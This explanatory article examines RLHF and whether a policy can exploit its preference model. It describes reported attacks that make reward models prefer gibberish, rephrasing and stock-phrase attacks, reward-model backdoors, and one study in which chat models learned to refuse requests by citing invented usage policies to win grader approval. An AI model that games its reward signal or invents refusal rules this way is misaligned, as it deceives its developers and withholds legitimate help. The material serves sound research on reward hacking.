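# Whether a Policy Can Find Inputs That Fool Its Preference Model, and How Human Feedback Limits This

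## How human judgments reach a policy through a preference model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. People compare answers, a second neural network called a preference model learns to predict their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that the preference model scores highly. Neural networks are easy to fool, and this training rewards any text that scores well, whatever the reason. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found meaningless strings that a top-ranked preference model scores above answers by OpenAI's GPT-5. Yet chat models trained this way do not answer in gibberish.

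The policy is the language model being trained. For any prompt, it gives each possible answer a probability. The second network is the preference model, which many papers call a reward model. Its scores approximate the intended goal, which is what the people running the training want from the answers. They use an approximation because, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, nobody can write human preferences down as a precise function for a computer to optimise.

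### The training loop

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used the loop to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) still treat the same sequence as the standard one.

The loop needs a model that already answers fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, had them write good answers to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The policy begins as a copy of the resulting model, and the training objective later measures how far the policy has moved from it.

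For each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor then ranked between four and nine sampled answers from best to worst. A single ranking supplies many pairwise comparisons, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine.

The researchers then trained the preference model on these comparisons. They started with a 6-billion-parameter language model, whose last layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word. They replaced that layer with one that outputs a single number, the score for a given prompt and answer.

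No person takes part in the final stage. The policy receives a prompt and samples an answer, and the preference model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the policy, making answers more probable if they scored better than expected and less probable if they scored worse. Ouyang and colleagues ran this for 256,000 answers to about 31,000 prompts. Apart from a penalty in the objective below, the update depends only on the score, so it matters whether an answer is true, or even in a human language, only if that changes the score.

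### Why a model stands in for people

Contractors could in principle score the policy's answers themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues scaled up learning from human comparisons to simulated robots and Atari games. They called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive", and their figures support this. Their Atari agents played for 50 million time steps with feedback from 5,500 human comparisons between clips less than two seconds long. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing.

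Each comparison covered two clips of 25 steps, so people watched roughly half a percent of the gameplay. At the same rates, watching all the gameplay from one run of one game would have taken a million comparisons, about a thousand hours of work, and $7,200.

The saving in human labels is smaller for language models, though still considerable. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained versions of GPT-2 on 2 million sampled answers per run, using between 5,000 and 60,000 human labels, each a choice of the best among four answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked somewhere between 130,000 and 300,000 answers, about as many as the policy produced in a single run. The same labels served several runs, however, because Ouyang and colleagues used one preference model for every policy they trained with PPO, at three sizes and in more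 than one variant.

Human scoring would also slow training. PPO updated the InstructGPT policy after every 512 answers, or about 500 times in a run, and each update would have had to wait for contractors to read the batch.

### From comparisons to scores

Raters supply comparisons, while the policy's training needs a score for each single answer. Asking for scores directly works poorly: Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$, it reads

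$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where $r(x,A)$ is the score of answer $A$ to that prompt. Equal scores give a probability of one half. In general the gap between the two scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater picks $A$. If 80% of raters prefer $A$ to $B$, the odds are 4 to 1, and the gap that fits is ln 4, or about 1.39. Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players gives an estimate of one player's chance of beating the other.

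Fitting the preference model means adjusting its weights so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices contractors made. For each pair, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the recorded choice. Usually only one contractor judges each pair, so the model has to learn a probability such as 80% from many similar pairs. The judgments are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, preference models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors who had supplied their training data, and 70% of those made by other contractors.

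Christiano and colleagues built some of this noise into the fit by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. People make mistakes at a steady rate even when one option is far better, but the plain formula gives such mistakes almost no probability.

Even without noise, a single comparison gives little information about why the rater preferred one answer. Liu and colleagues use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious, and any of these differences could explain the choice. Only statistics over many pairs can separate these explanations, and if long answers also tend to be accurate, a preference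 model may learn to reward length.

### Scores for answers unlike any that raters compared

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so their choices don't determine how an answer to one prompt should score against an answer to another.

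Comparisons also constrain little beyond the scores of the kinds of answers that raters compared, and this gap matters more for whether a policy can fool its preference model. Suppose that every answer in the data was grammatical English. One preference model might give scrambled lists of words a score of −5 and another might give them +5, and both could fit the data equally well, since no scrambled list appears in any pair. The score a particular network gives such a list is an extrapolation that depends on the network's design, its earlier training and chance details of the fitting.

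Liu and colleagues give the algebra behind this. In their simplest version, the preference model's last layer computes a weighted sum

$$r(x,y) = \eta^{\top} \phi(x,y)$$

in which $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers, or features, by which the network represents prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and $\eta$ is the list of weights. A network built on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, has 4,096 such features. Put this sum into the Bradley-Terry formula, and each comparison bears on the weights only through the difference between the two answers' features. If the compared answers never differ along some direction in the space of features, the data leave the weight along that direction open. Fluency could be such a direction. Where all the compared answers are fluent, raters' choices cannot establish how much fluency should count, and an answer that is unusual in just this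 respect receives a score that no human judgment has checked.

Extrapolated scores may still be right. Ziegler and colleagues built their preference model on a language model because the task requires an understanding of language, and such a network has already learned a lot about what ordinary text looks like. It may give random strings low scores even if humans never labeled any, but the human comparisons don't guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that preference models with the same training data can behave very differently on inputs that depart from that data, as one would expect if the data don't determine these scores.

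### The training objective

Once they have a preference model, developers train the policy to make the following quantity as large as possible on average, over the prompts in the training set and the answers that the policy itself samples:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The first term, $r(x,y)$, is the preference model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In the second term, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current policy gives that answer, and $\rho(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives it. The logarithm of their ratio is zero when the two probabilities are equal, positive when training has made the answer more likely, and negative when training has made it less likely.

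The factor $\beta$ (beta) is a positive number that sets how much such changes reduce the score. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02. At that setting, an answer that is now 100 times as probable as under the starting model loses 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09. Values of beta from different papers are hard to compare because the size of the scores varies. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to a variance of 1 on the starting model's answers, whereas Ouyang and colleagues describe only shifting the zero point.

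The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the starting model. Lambert describes this divergence as a distance between the two models' probabilities. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The whole deduction is called the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues apply the penalty at each token, the word or word fragment that the model produces in one step. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the tokens' logarithms add up to the one in the formula.

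Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and to stop the policy from moving too far from the range where the scores are valid. In their writing-style tasks, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked raters to judge only style. For these tasks they adjusted beta during training, rather than holding it fixed, to reach a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats (units based on natural logarithms) for cheerful text. The training objective for the main version of InstructGPT also rewards the policy for predicting text from GPT-3's original training data. Ouyang and colleagues added this term because RLHF had lowered the model's results on some standard language tests.

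### Fitting once or refitting

The formulas do not specify when raters compare answers. In the simplest arrangement, which Ziegler and colleagues call offline, raters compare answers from the starting model before optimisation begins, and the preference model then stays fixed. As training changes the policy, its answers can diverge from those the raters compared, and more of the preference model's scores are then extrapolations.

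In the online arrangement, raters keep comparing answers sampled from the current policy, so their judgments are on-policy feedback. Developers refit the preference model as the labels arrive. Ziegler and colleagues refitted theirs 19 times during a run, each time on all the labels collected so far, and paused the policy's training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected ratings and fitted the preference model in parallel. For the Atari games, they fitted the preference model to only the latest 3,000 labels so that new labels carried enough weight.

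Ziegler and colleagues found the online arrangement hard to run. A bug in any part broke the whole process, and by the time they identified a poor rater, the preference model might already have been trained on some of that rater's labels. They recommended working in batches instead, which means fitting the preference model, training the policy against it while it stays fixed, then collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers and repeating the process. Ouyang and colleagues describe their loop as repeatable in this way. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models trained only to imitate demonstrations, and a smaller share came from policies already trained with PPO, so InstructGPT is closer to the offline arrangement than to the online one.

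## What an adversarial input to a preference model is, and the evidence that such inputs exist

Any preference model gives wrong scores to some answers. An adversarial input is an answer that fails the intended goal but gets a high score because of such an error. A high score here means one higher than the starting model's usual answers to the same prompt would get, since an answer has to beat those before training makes it more common. A bad answer with a low score does no harm, because training makes it rarer.

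Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, put the core of this into symbols. In their definition, an attack on a preference model succeeds if it produces two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ such that

$$r(x,y_1) > r(x,y_2) \quad \text{while} \quad g(x,y_1) < g(x,y_2)$$

where $r$ is the preference model's score and $g$ is the score that human values would give. Experimenters approximate $g$ with human judges or with a gold model, a larger preference model whose scores they treat as the truth.

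### Ordinary errors and honest disagreement

This condition alone is too easy to meet. InstructGPT's preference models often mispredicted even their own contractors' choices, and a preference model can misorder two answers of nearly equal quality by chance. Bukharin and colleagues therefore added a stricter test for experiments with a gold model. The bad answer's preference-model score must be above the starting model's average, and its gold score must be at least 1.96 standard deviations below the starting model's average gold score. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms met the loose condition on 18.8% of the test prompts and the strict one on none.

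A fixed preference model always gives the same text the same score, so "random" error here means error without a pattern. A policy gains from errors that recur whenever an answer has some property, such as flattery. If errors instead raise the scores of some flattering answers and lower the scores of others, the policy gains nothing by flattering more.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one property at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A second rewrite produced a plain counterpart, so both versions had been through the same process. For each property, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four open preference models.

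People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the preference models scored it higher slightly less often. The models' scores still went against the human majority on about 40% of individual pairs. Random guessing would do so on 50%, so the scores were not much better than noise on these pairs, but the errors didn't favour flattery. For jargon and vagueness, the scores went against the majority on more than half of the pairs and favoured the jargon-heavy or vague version much more often than people did, which a policy could exploit.

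Disagreement among raters does not by itself make an answer adversarial. If 55% of raters prefer answer $A$ and 45% prefer $B$, the Bradley-Terry formula gives $A$ a score about 0.2 higher than $B$'s. That gap is correct even though nearly half of the raters would disagree with it. An answer is adversarial only if the raters as a group reject it, or at least rank it well below where its score puts it.

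Experimenters can also expose errors without measuring quality on a scale. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) starts with a pair of answers that people and the preference model rank in the same order. It then changes the wording without changing the substance or the human ranking, and checks whether the preference model's ranking flips. If it does, the model now gives the higher score to the answer people still consider worse.

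One method finds the words that most affect the preference model's score and has GPT-4o rephrase only those, repeating until the model's ranking of two answers flips. In one example, a user says that drinking makes them feel better. One answer suggests breathing exercises, and the other expresses pleasure that the user enjoys drinking. After both are lightly rephrased, the preference model ranks the second answer higher.

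Another method appends stock phrases to the answers. In one example, the question is when the Declaration of Independence was signed. The better answer gives August 2, 1776, followed by a warning that the response may be harmful or misleading. The worse answer gives July 4, followed by an assurance that it is "helpful and safe for general users". With these phrases added, the preference model switches to the worse answer. This pair doesn't fit the definition of an adversarial input well, however, because a person might reasonably mark down an answer that includes such a warning.

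*Preference Instability in Reward Models* also covers backdoors, in which someone poisons the preference model's training data so that a trigger word in the prompt reverses the model's ranking. A policy doesn't write its own prompts, so it couldn't exploit this error by itself.

### Gibberish inputs, readable exploits and rater-fooling answers

High-scoring bad answers also differ in whom they fool. A gibberish input fools only the preference model, since any reader can see that it is meaningless. A readable exploit is fluent text that the model scores too highly, for example because it is padded, but that a careful rater would mark down. A rater-fooling answer is a bad answer that the human raters prefer.

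Answers that fool the raters are not, strictly speaking, adversarial inputs to the preference model, because the model correctly predicts the raters' preferences. The raters misjudge what the developers want. New human comparisons can correct a score only if the raters disagree with it, so they will confirm the high scores of these answers.

Some answers are hard to classify, such as a correct answer padded to three times its necessary length. It meets the intended goal far better than a false answer would, and fails only in comparison with its shorter version. If the preference model scores the padded answer higher but raters prefer the short one, the padded answer is a readable exploit. If raters choose the padded answer because they find it more thorough, the higher score matches their preference, and the remaining question is whether the extra length actually helps the reader.

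Lists raise a similar difficulty. Across the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, the version formatted as a list won 89.5% of the time, but the human majority mostly preferred it too. The four preference models disagreed with that majority on only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five properties. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the models' training data, annotators picked the list in 65.5% of the cases where only one of the two answers had one. All these people may simply like lists, so anyone claiming that lists fool raters would need to argue that this preference is mistaken.

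Whether a fluent but wrong answer counts as a readable exploit or a rater-fooling answer depends on the raters and their working conditions as well as on the answer itself. For example, a preference model might give a high score to a confident but wrong proof. If the raters follow the steps and find the error, the high score is the model's mistake, and the proof is a readable exploit. If they have only a few minutes and accept the proof, it is a rater-fooling answer.

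Some adversarial inputs are also hard to classify as either gibberish or readable exploits. Bukharin and colleagues found that one preference model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. Such an answer is grammatical, but a reader could reject it without reading carefully. Another model gave high scores to long, ordinary-looking text with nonsense in the middle, which a rater might miss when skimming.

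### The search for high-scoring gibberish

The clearest evidence for gibberish inputs comes from an attack by Zhang and colleagues. A language model's tokenizer represents text as a list of numbers, each standing for a token in its vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues placed a fixed mapping between the attacking language model and the target preference model. The attacker writes text, the mapping changes what each number stands for, and the target scores the result as an answer to the original prompt.

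The mapping took two forms. In the first, the attacker was Qwen3-8B and the main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of preference models. The Llama tokenizer decoded Qwen's token numbers using its own vocabulary, so a fluent sentence from Qwen became unrelated fragments. Numbers too high for the Llama vocabulary all became its last entry, which probably explains why the name of one unused vocabulary slot recurs throughout a printed sample. In the second, the attacker was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which shares the target's tokenizer, and the mapping was a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary.

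The attacker received only scores from the target. It wrote eight answers of up to 2,048 tokens to each of 10,000 prompts from real user conversations. Zhang and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which adjusts probabilities much as PPO does but compares each score with the average for its group of eight. The adjustments applied to the attacker's own tokens, before the mapping. The weight of the KL penalty was zero, so nothing kept the attacker near its starting point.

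They then tested the attackers on 100 other prompts with eight answers each, and counted an answer as a success if it scored above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. They repeated the experiment on a second target, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with the two attackers' roles swapped. The two targets score on different scales, so means can be compared only within a column.

| Answers | Llama target: mean score | Llama target: success rate | Qwen target: mean score | Qwen target: success rate |
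|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Attacker with a different tokenizer | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Attacker with a shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The high means reflect high scores across most outputs, not a few lucky ones. With the shuffled vocabulary and the Llama target, even the lowest of the eight scores for each prompt averaged 42.78. With the same vocabulary and the Qwen target, 743 of 800 answers succeeded. At least one answer succeeded on 94 of the 100 prompts, and the other six prompts accounted for 48 of the 57 failures.

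One test prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attacker's answer repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. It scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

Honest disagreement among raters could not explain gaps this large. The mean score for the shuffled vocabulary is 26.3 points higher than the mean for GPT-5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this gap predicts odds of about 260 billion to one in favor of a rater choosing the gibberish.

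The high score also depends on having almost the whole string. Zhang and colleagues took answers from the attacker that used a different tokenizer, truncated them at intervals of 256 tokens, and scored the truncated versions with the Llama target. The shortest versions had negative average scores. The average was still only about 7 at 1,792 tokens, then jumped above 30 when the final 256 tokens were included. The attacker received scores only for complete answers during training, so it was not rewarded for making the earlier parts score well on their own. A filter that looks only for high-scoring fragments might therefore miss such an answer.

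### Rare strings in a very large space

The random-token control rules out the simpler explanation that the target gives high scores to anything unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues drew sequences of 2,048 tokens at random, and none of the 800 beat GPT-5's answer with the Llama target. If even 0.5% of random sequences could beat that answer, the chance of seeing none would have been about 2%.

Scrambling alone rarely worked either. Before any training, the answers passed through the shuffled vocabulary scored −18.15 on average, well below the score for random tokens, and only nine of the 800 succeeded. The mapping stayed fixed while the success rate rose to 100%, so the improvement came from the search.

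High-scoring gibberish is thus rare among all gibberish, but there may still be a lot of it. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are roughly $10^{10460}$ sequences of 2,048 tokens. If only one in $10^{1000}$ scored well, there would still be about $10^{9460}$ successful strings. The control shows that finding these strings takes a search, and the trained attackers show that scores alone can guide it.

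It is possible to search every response that is one token long. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had ten open preference models each score every token in their vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

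Most tokens scored low and a few scored much higher. In a 3-billion-parameter model, "freedom" ranked first and fragments of computer code filled most of the bottom places. The code-like fragment ".life" ranked sixth, but the tokens around it were ordinary words such as "love" and "imagination". So for very short answers, which can't contain long patterns, these models ranked nonsense roughly as a person would.

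Christian and colleagues also searched for longer answers. They swapped tokens one after another, using the gradients of a 2-billion-parameter model, which indicate how changing each token would affect the score. The best single-token answer, "LOVE", had scored 4.56. For the same question, the search found a three-token answer that scored 9.45, consisting of two asterisks (the markup for bold type), the word "LIFE" and a full stop.

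With the one-word limit removed, the search turned a row of x's into an answer containing "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!", which scored 9.68. A reader can still make out its subject, so it is closer to broken English than to the strings that Zhang and colleagues found. But it is independent evidence that an answer can score highly without being grammatical.

A search for the text that the same model scores lowest found strings of code, much like the material in the high-scoring answers against the Llama target. The two studies used different preference models and text of very different lengths, but the contrast fits the finding that short pieces of the long attacks score badly. A preference model can give a low score to every fragment of a string and still give a high score to the whole string.

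### Attackers that write without a mapping

None of this establishes that a policy trained in the usual way would produce such strings. In ordinary RLHF, the preference model receives exactly what the policy writes. With the mapping in between, the attacker's first answers were ordinary text that reached the target as gibberish, so the search started from nonsense and did not have to get there from fluent text.

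Zhang and colleagues report no run without a mapping. They also switched off the KL penalty, although in this set-up it would have kept the attacker's tokens close to fluent text only before the mapping, and the preference model would still have received the scrambled version.

Bukharin and colleagues trained an attacker that had no mapping, in order to collect examples for improving preference models. It began as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and answered prompts in ordinary text. As long as the score from the target preference model stayed above a threshold, the starting model's average, the attacker's reward was that score minus a multiple of a second preference model's score. This favored answers that the target scored high and the second model scored very low. The attack depended on both the weighting and the threshold. In the experiment with a gold model, the success rate under the strict test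 fell from 93% to 16% when the two scores had equal weight, and to zero without the threshold.

Bukharin and colleagues ran the attack on three leading preference models. Four human annotators judged 50 pairs of answers for each method. They confirmed that the higher-scoring answer was worse in 100% of pairs for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for its 340-billion-parameter one. When the language model Llama 405B was the judge instead, it confirmed only 24% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers may fool such judges too.

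Zhang and colleagues describe this attacker as confined to human-readable answers, which fits most of what it found, such as text without punctuation. But the answers that fooled the 70-billion-parameter model had gibberish embedded in otherwise normal text. An attacker that starts from fluent writing can evidently reach some gibberish if its reward is designed to lead it there.

A second preference model used to detect errors will miss those that both models make, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. Such errors may be common. Christian and colleagues compared their ten models' rankings of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts with a ranking from a website where visitors choose between pairs. On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the models' rankings correlated at 0.55 with one another on average, but only at 0.29 with the human ranking. Part of that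 difference may not be error, since the visitors were not a representative sample and saw pictures alongside the names.

Bukharin and colleagues compared their attack with the closest thing to ordinary training in these experiments. They optimised a policy for the target's score in the normal way, but for three times as many steps as gave the best policy. The human annotators counted between 18% and 24% of the resulting answers as successful attacks. In the experiment with a gold model, about 1% passed the strict test on new prompts. Many of the answers were good, with minor quirks such as excessive formatting. Against the three leading preference models, the tripled run lasted only 240 steps, so a much longer one might end differently.

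## Why training seldom leads a policy to gibberish

High-scoring gibberish exists, but an ordinary policy starts out writing fluent text and learns only from answers it samples. A random-looking string is so improbable that the policy never samples it. The KL penalty also discourages improbable answers. It does much less to prevent repetitive nonsense, and in theory it can fail completely if scoring errors are sometimes extreme.

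### Answers the policy never samples

PPO and GRPO are both policy-gradient methods. At each step they move the network's weights in the direction of the average, over a batch of sampled answers, of

$$A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. The advantage $A(x,y)$ is how far the answer scored above or below expectation, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes the answer more probable. An answer outside the batch contributes nothing to the average, however well it would have scored.

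Learning from demonstrations has no such limit, because a person supplies the text. If a nonsense string appeared in the demonstrations often enough, the policy would learn to write it, however improbable it had been before. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the same contrast, explaining that RLHF is more than fine-tuning with a different loss because the policy samples from its own current distribution.

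If a policy gives each token in a 50-token string a probability of 1 in 10,000, given the tokens before it, the whole string has a probability of $(10^{-4})^{50} = 10^{-200}$. The InstructGPT policy sampled 256,000 answers in a run, so the expected number of times it would write this string is about $10^{-195}$. A run a trillion times longer would raise that number only to about $10^{-183}$.

Many different strings might score well, and the policy needs to produce only one of them, so their total probability matters. At any step, at most 10,000 tokens can each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so there are at most $10^{200}$ strings of 50 such tokens. Even if $10^{150}$ of them scored highly, the chance of sampling one of them would be $10^{-50}$.

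An update also changes the probabilities of answers outside the batch, because all answers depend on the same weights. If training rewards one flattering answer, other flattering answers become more likely too. An update could by chance make an unseen gibberish string more likely, but the string's own score doesn't affect the update, so there is no reason to expect the change to favour strings that score well.

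### Exploits that small steps can reach

Sampling offers little protection against a quirk that the policy can approach gradually. Suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers contain a compliment to the user, that each compliment has a 1% chance of leading to another, and that the preference model scores every extra compliment slightly higher. The starting model gives five compliments in an answer with probability $10^{-10}$, so a run of 256,000 of its answers would almost certainly include none like that. But a batch of 512 contains about five answers with a single compliment, and training makes those more common. Once the chance of each compliment, including the first, has risen to 50%, one answer in 32 has at least five, or about 16 per batch.

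At every step on such a path, the next variant must be common enough to appear in some batch and must score higher than what the policy usually writes by then. A path from fluent prose to a meaningless string would probably fail the second condition, since a stray token in a good answer tends to lower its rating from both preference models and people. The attack by Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from nonsense. Its first answers differed in score, and GRPO needs only such differences to start raising the score.

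An experiment without a KL penalty gives some idea of where ordinary sampling leads. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three small chat models for up to 1,200 steps against language models they had fine-tuned to grade answers from 0 to 9. Some of these graders reasoned in writing before giving a grade. The chat models trained against the reasoning graders found a strategy that any reader can follow. They refused the request, claimed that it violated a usage policy they had invented to fit it, and added an assessment approving of the refusal. With this strategy, a model based on Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing test judged by GPT-4.1.

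Chat models already refuse some requests by citing rules, so training could plausibly reach this strategy in small steps. A grader that reasons in words may also reject gibberish more reliably than a network that outputs a single number, so the result does not show that sampling alone would keep every policy's output readable.

Policies trained without a KL penalty often become less fluent. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training for reward alone produced less fluent, less varied text. They do not attribute all of this to bad scores, because even with a perfect scoring function, the ideal policy without a penalty would always write the single highest-scoring answer to a prompt.

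### The best policy under the KL penalty

The penalty changes which policy training aims for. For a fixed prompt, the objective from the first section is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]$$

with the prompt left out of the notation. To find the policy that maximises it, define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by an exponential of the score:

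$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)} + \beta \log Z$. Substitute this into the objective, and $\rho$ cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, which is smallest when the two policies are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

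Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior and the exponentiated score as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same algebra for agents that take a series of actions. In both cases, an answer with zero probability under the starting model stays impossible. But language models normally give every string some probability, so a high enough score can make up for a low starting probability, however low it is.

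The 50-token string shows how high that score has to be. Assume for simplicity that all ordinary answers have the same score and that the string scores $a$ points more. Under the best policy, the string takes up half of all the probability when

$$10^{-200} \times e^{a/\beta} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad a = \beta \times 200 \ln 10 \approx 460.5\,\beta$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the required lead is about 46 points. The string's probability jumps from about 1 in 37,000 at a lead of 45 to 99.99% at a lead of 47. The required lead falls to 23 points with $\beta = 0.05$ and to only 0.05 with $\beta = 0.0001$.

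Because ordinary answers differ in score, the string has to beat $\beta \log Z$, which lies between their average and highest scores and moves towards the highest as $\beta$ gets smaller. A weak penalty therefore also makes good ordinary answers harder for the string to beat.

The gibberish in the attack by Zhang and colleagues scored an average of 26.3 points higher than GPT-5's answers. For a 50-token string, the penalty would outweigh that lead at $\beta = 0.1$, but at 0.05 the string would make up nearly all of the best policy's output. The comparison is rough because preference models score on different scales. Against the Qwen-based target, for example, the larger of the two average leads was under 9 points.

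Longer strings also need a larger lead. The attack strings had up to 2,048 tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$ and a probability of 1 in 10,000 per token, a string that long would need a lead of about 1,900 points. The actual strings were quite repetitive, so they would need a smaller lead.

Training may not reach the optimal policy. At $\beta = 0.0001$, the 50-token string needs almost no lead in reward to dominate the optimum, but a policy that initially gives the string a probability of $10^{-200}$ will still never sample it. For strings like this, the low chance of being sampled is a stronger barrier than the KL penalty.

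### Nonsense that costs little

The cost looks prohibitive because all 50 tokens were unlikely. Suppose instead that only the first ten have a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that the other 40 repeat what came before, each with a probability of 0.9. Language models readily continue a pattern once it is under way, so a figure like this is reasonable. The string's probability is now

$$(10^{-4})^{10} \times 0.9^{40} \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-42}$$

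and at $\beta = 0.1$ it needs a lead of about 9.6 points instead of 46. Nearly all of that comes from the first ten tokens. The 40 repeats together add 0.4.

A policy would not sample this string by chance either, but it would sample milder forms of repetition, such as an ordinary answer that repeats one of its own 20-token sentences. If the starting model begins such a repeat once in 1,000 answers and then copies each remaining token with a probability of 0.95, about one answer in 2,650 will contain the full repeat. A training run as long as InstructGPT's would produce nearly 100 such answers. The table gives the lead that each kind of answer needs in order to make up half of the best policy's output.

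| Answer | Starting probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 unlikely tokens | $10^{-200}$ | 46 | 23 | 9.2 | 0.05 |
| 10 unlikely tokens, 40 repeats | $1.5 \times 10^{-42}$ | 9.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary answer with one sentence repeated | 1 in 2,650 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.0008 |

If a preference model rewards repetition as thoroughness, neither sampling nor the penalty does much to stop a policy from drifting into repetition. Liu and colleagues, in their survey for statisticians, list repetitive and overly verbose text among the usual results of optimising a flawed score. Korbak and colleagues give the frequency of repetitions as one measure of collapse in policies trained without a penalty.

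The penalty does help in some experiments. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares policies trained by PPO with and without it. When the preference model was an ordinary one, the policy did much better with the penalty. The researchers then fine-tuned the preference model to be pessimistic, so that it would not overrate unfamiliar answers. Without a penalty, the policy trained on the pessimistic model's scores moved about ten times as far from the starting model, to a KL divergence of 114 instead of 11.6. But its win rate was higher, at 40.8% against 36.0%.

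Distance from the starting model was evidently not harmful in itself. The penalty discourages every large change from that model, including improvements. It can also fail to help. Liu, Yu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 with graders that did not reason, and their policies exploited the graders to a similar degree at every weight.

### When scoring errors have a heavy tail

A policy that writes an exploit in only one of every 100 answers incurs about a hundredth of the KL penalty, but it also gets only a hundredth of the gain in score. Whether the gain outweighs the penalty depends on how extreme the scores can get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) worked out when it does. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

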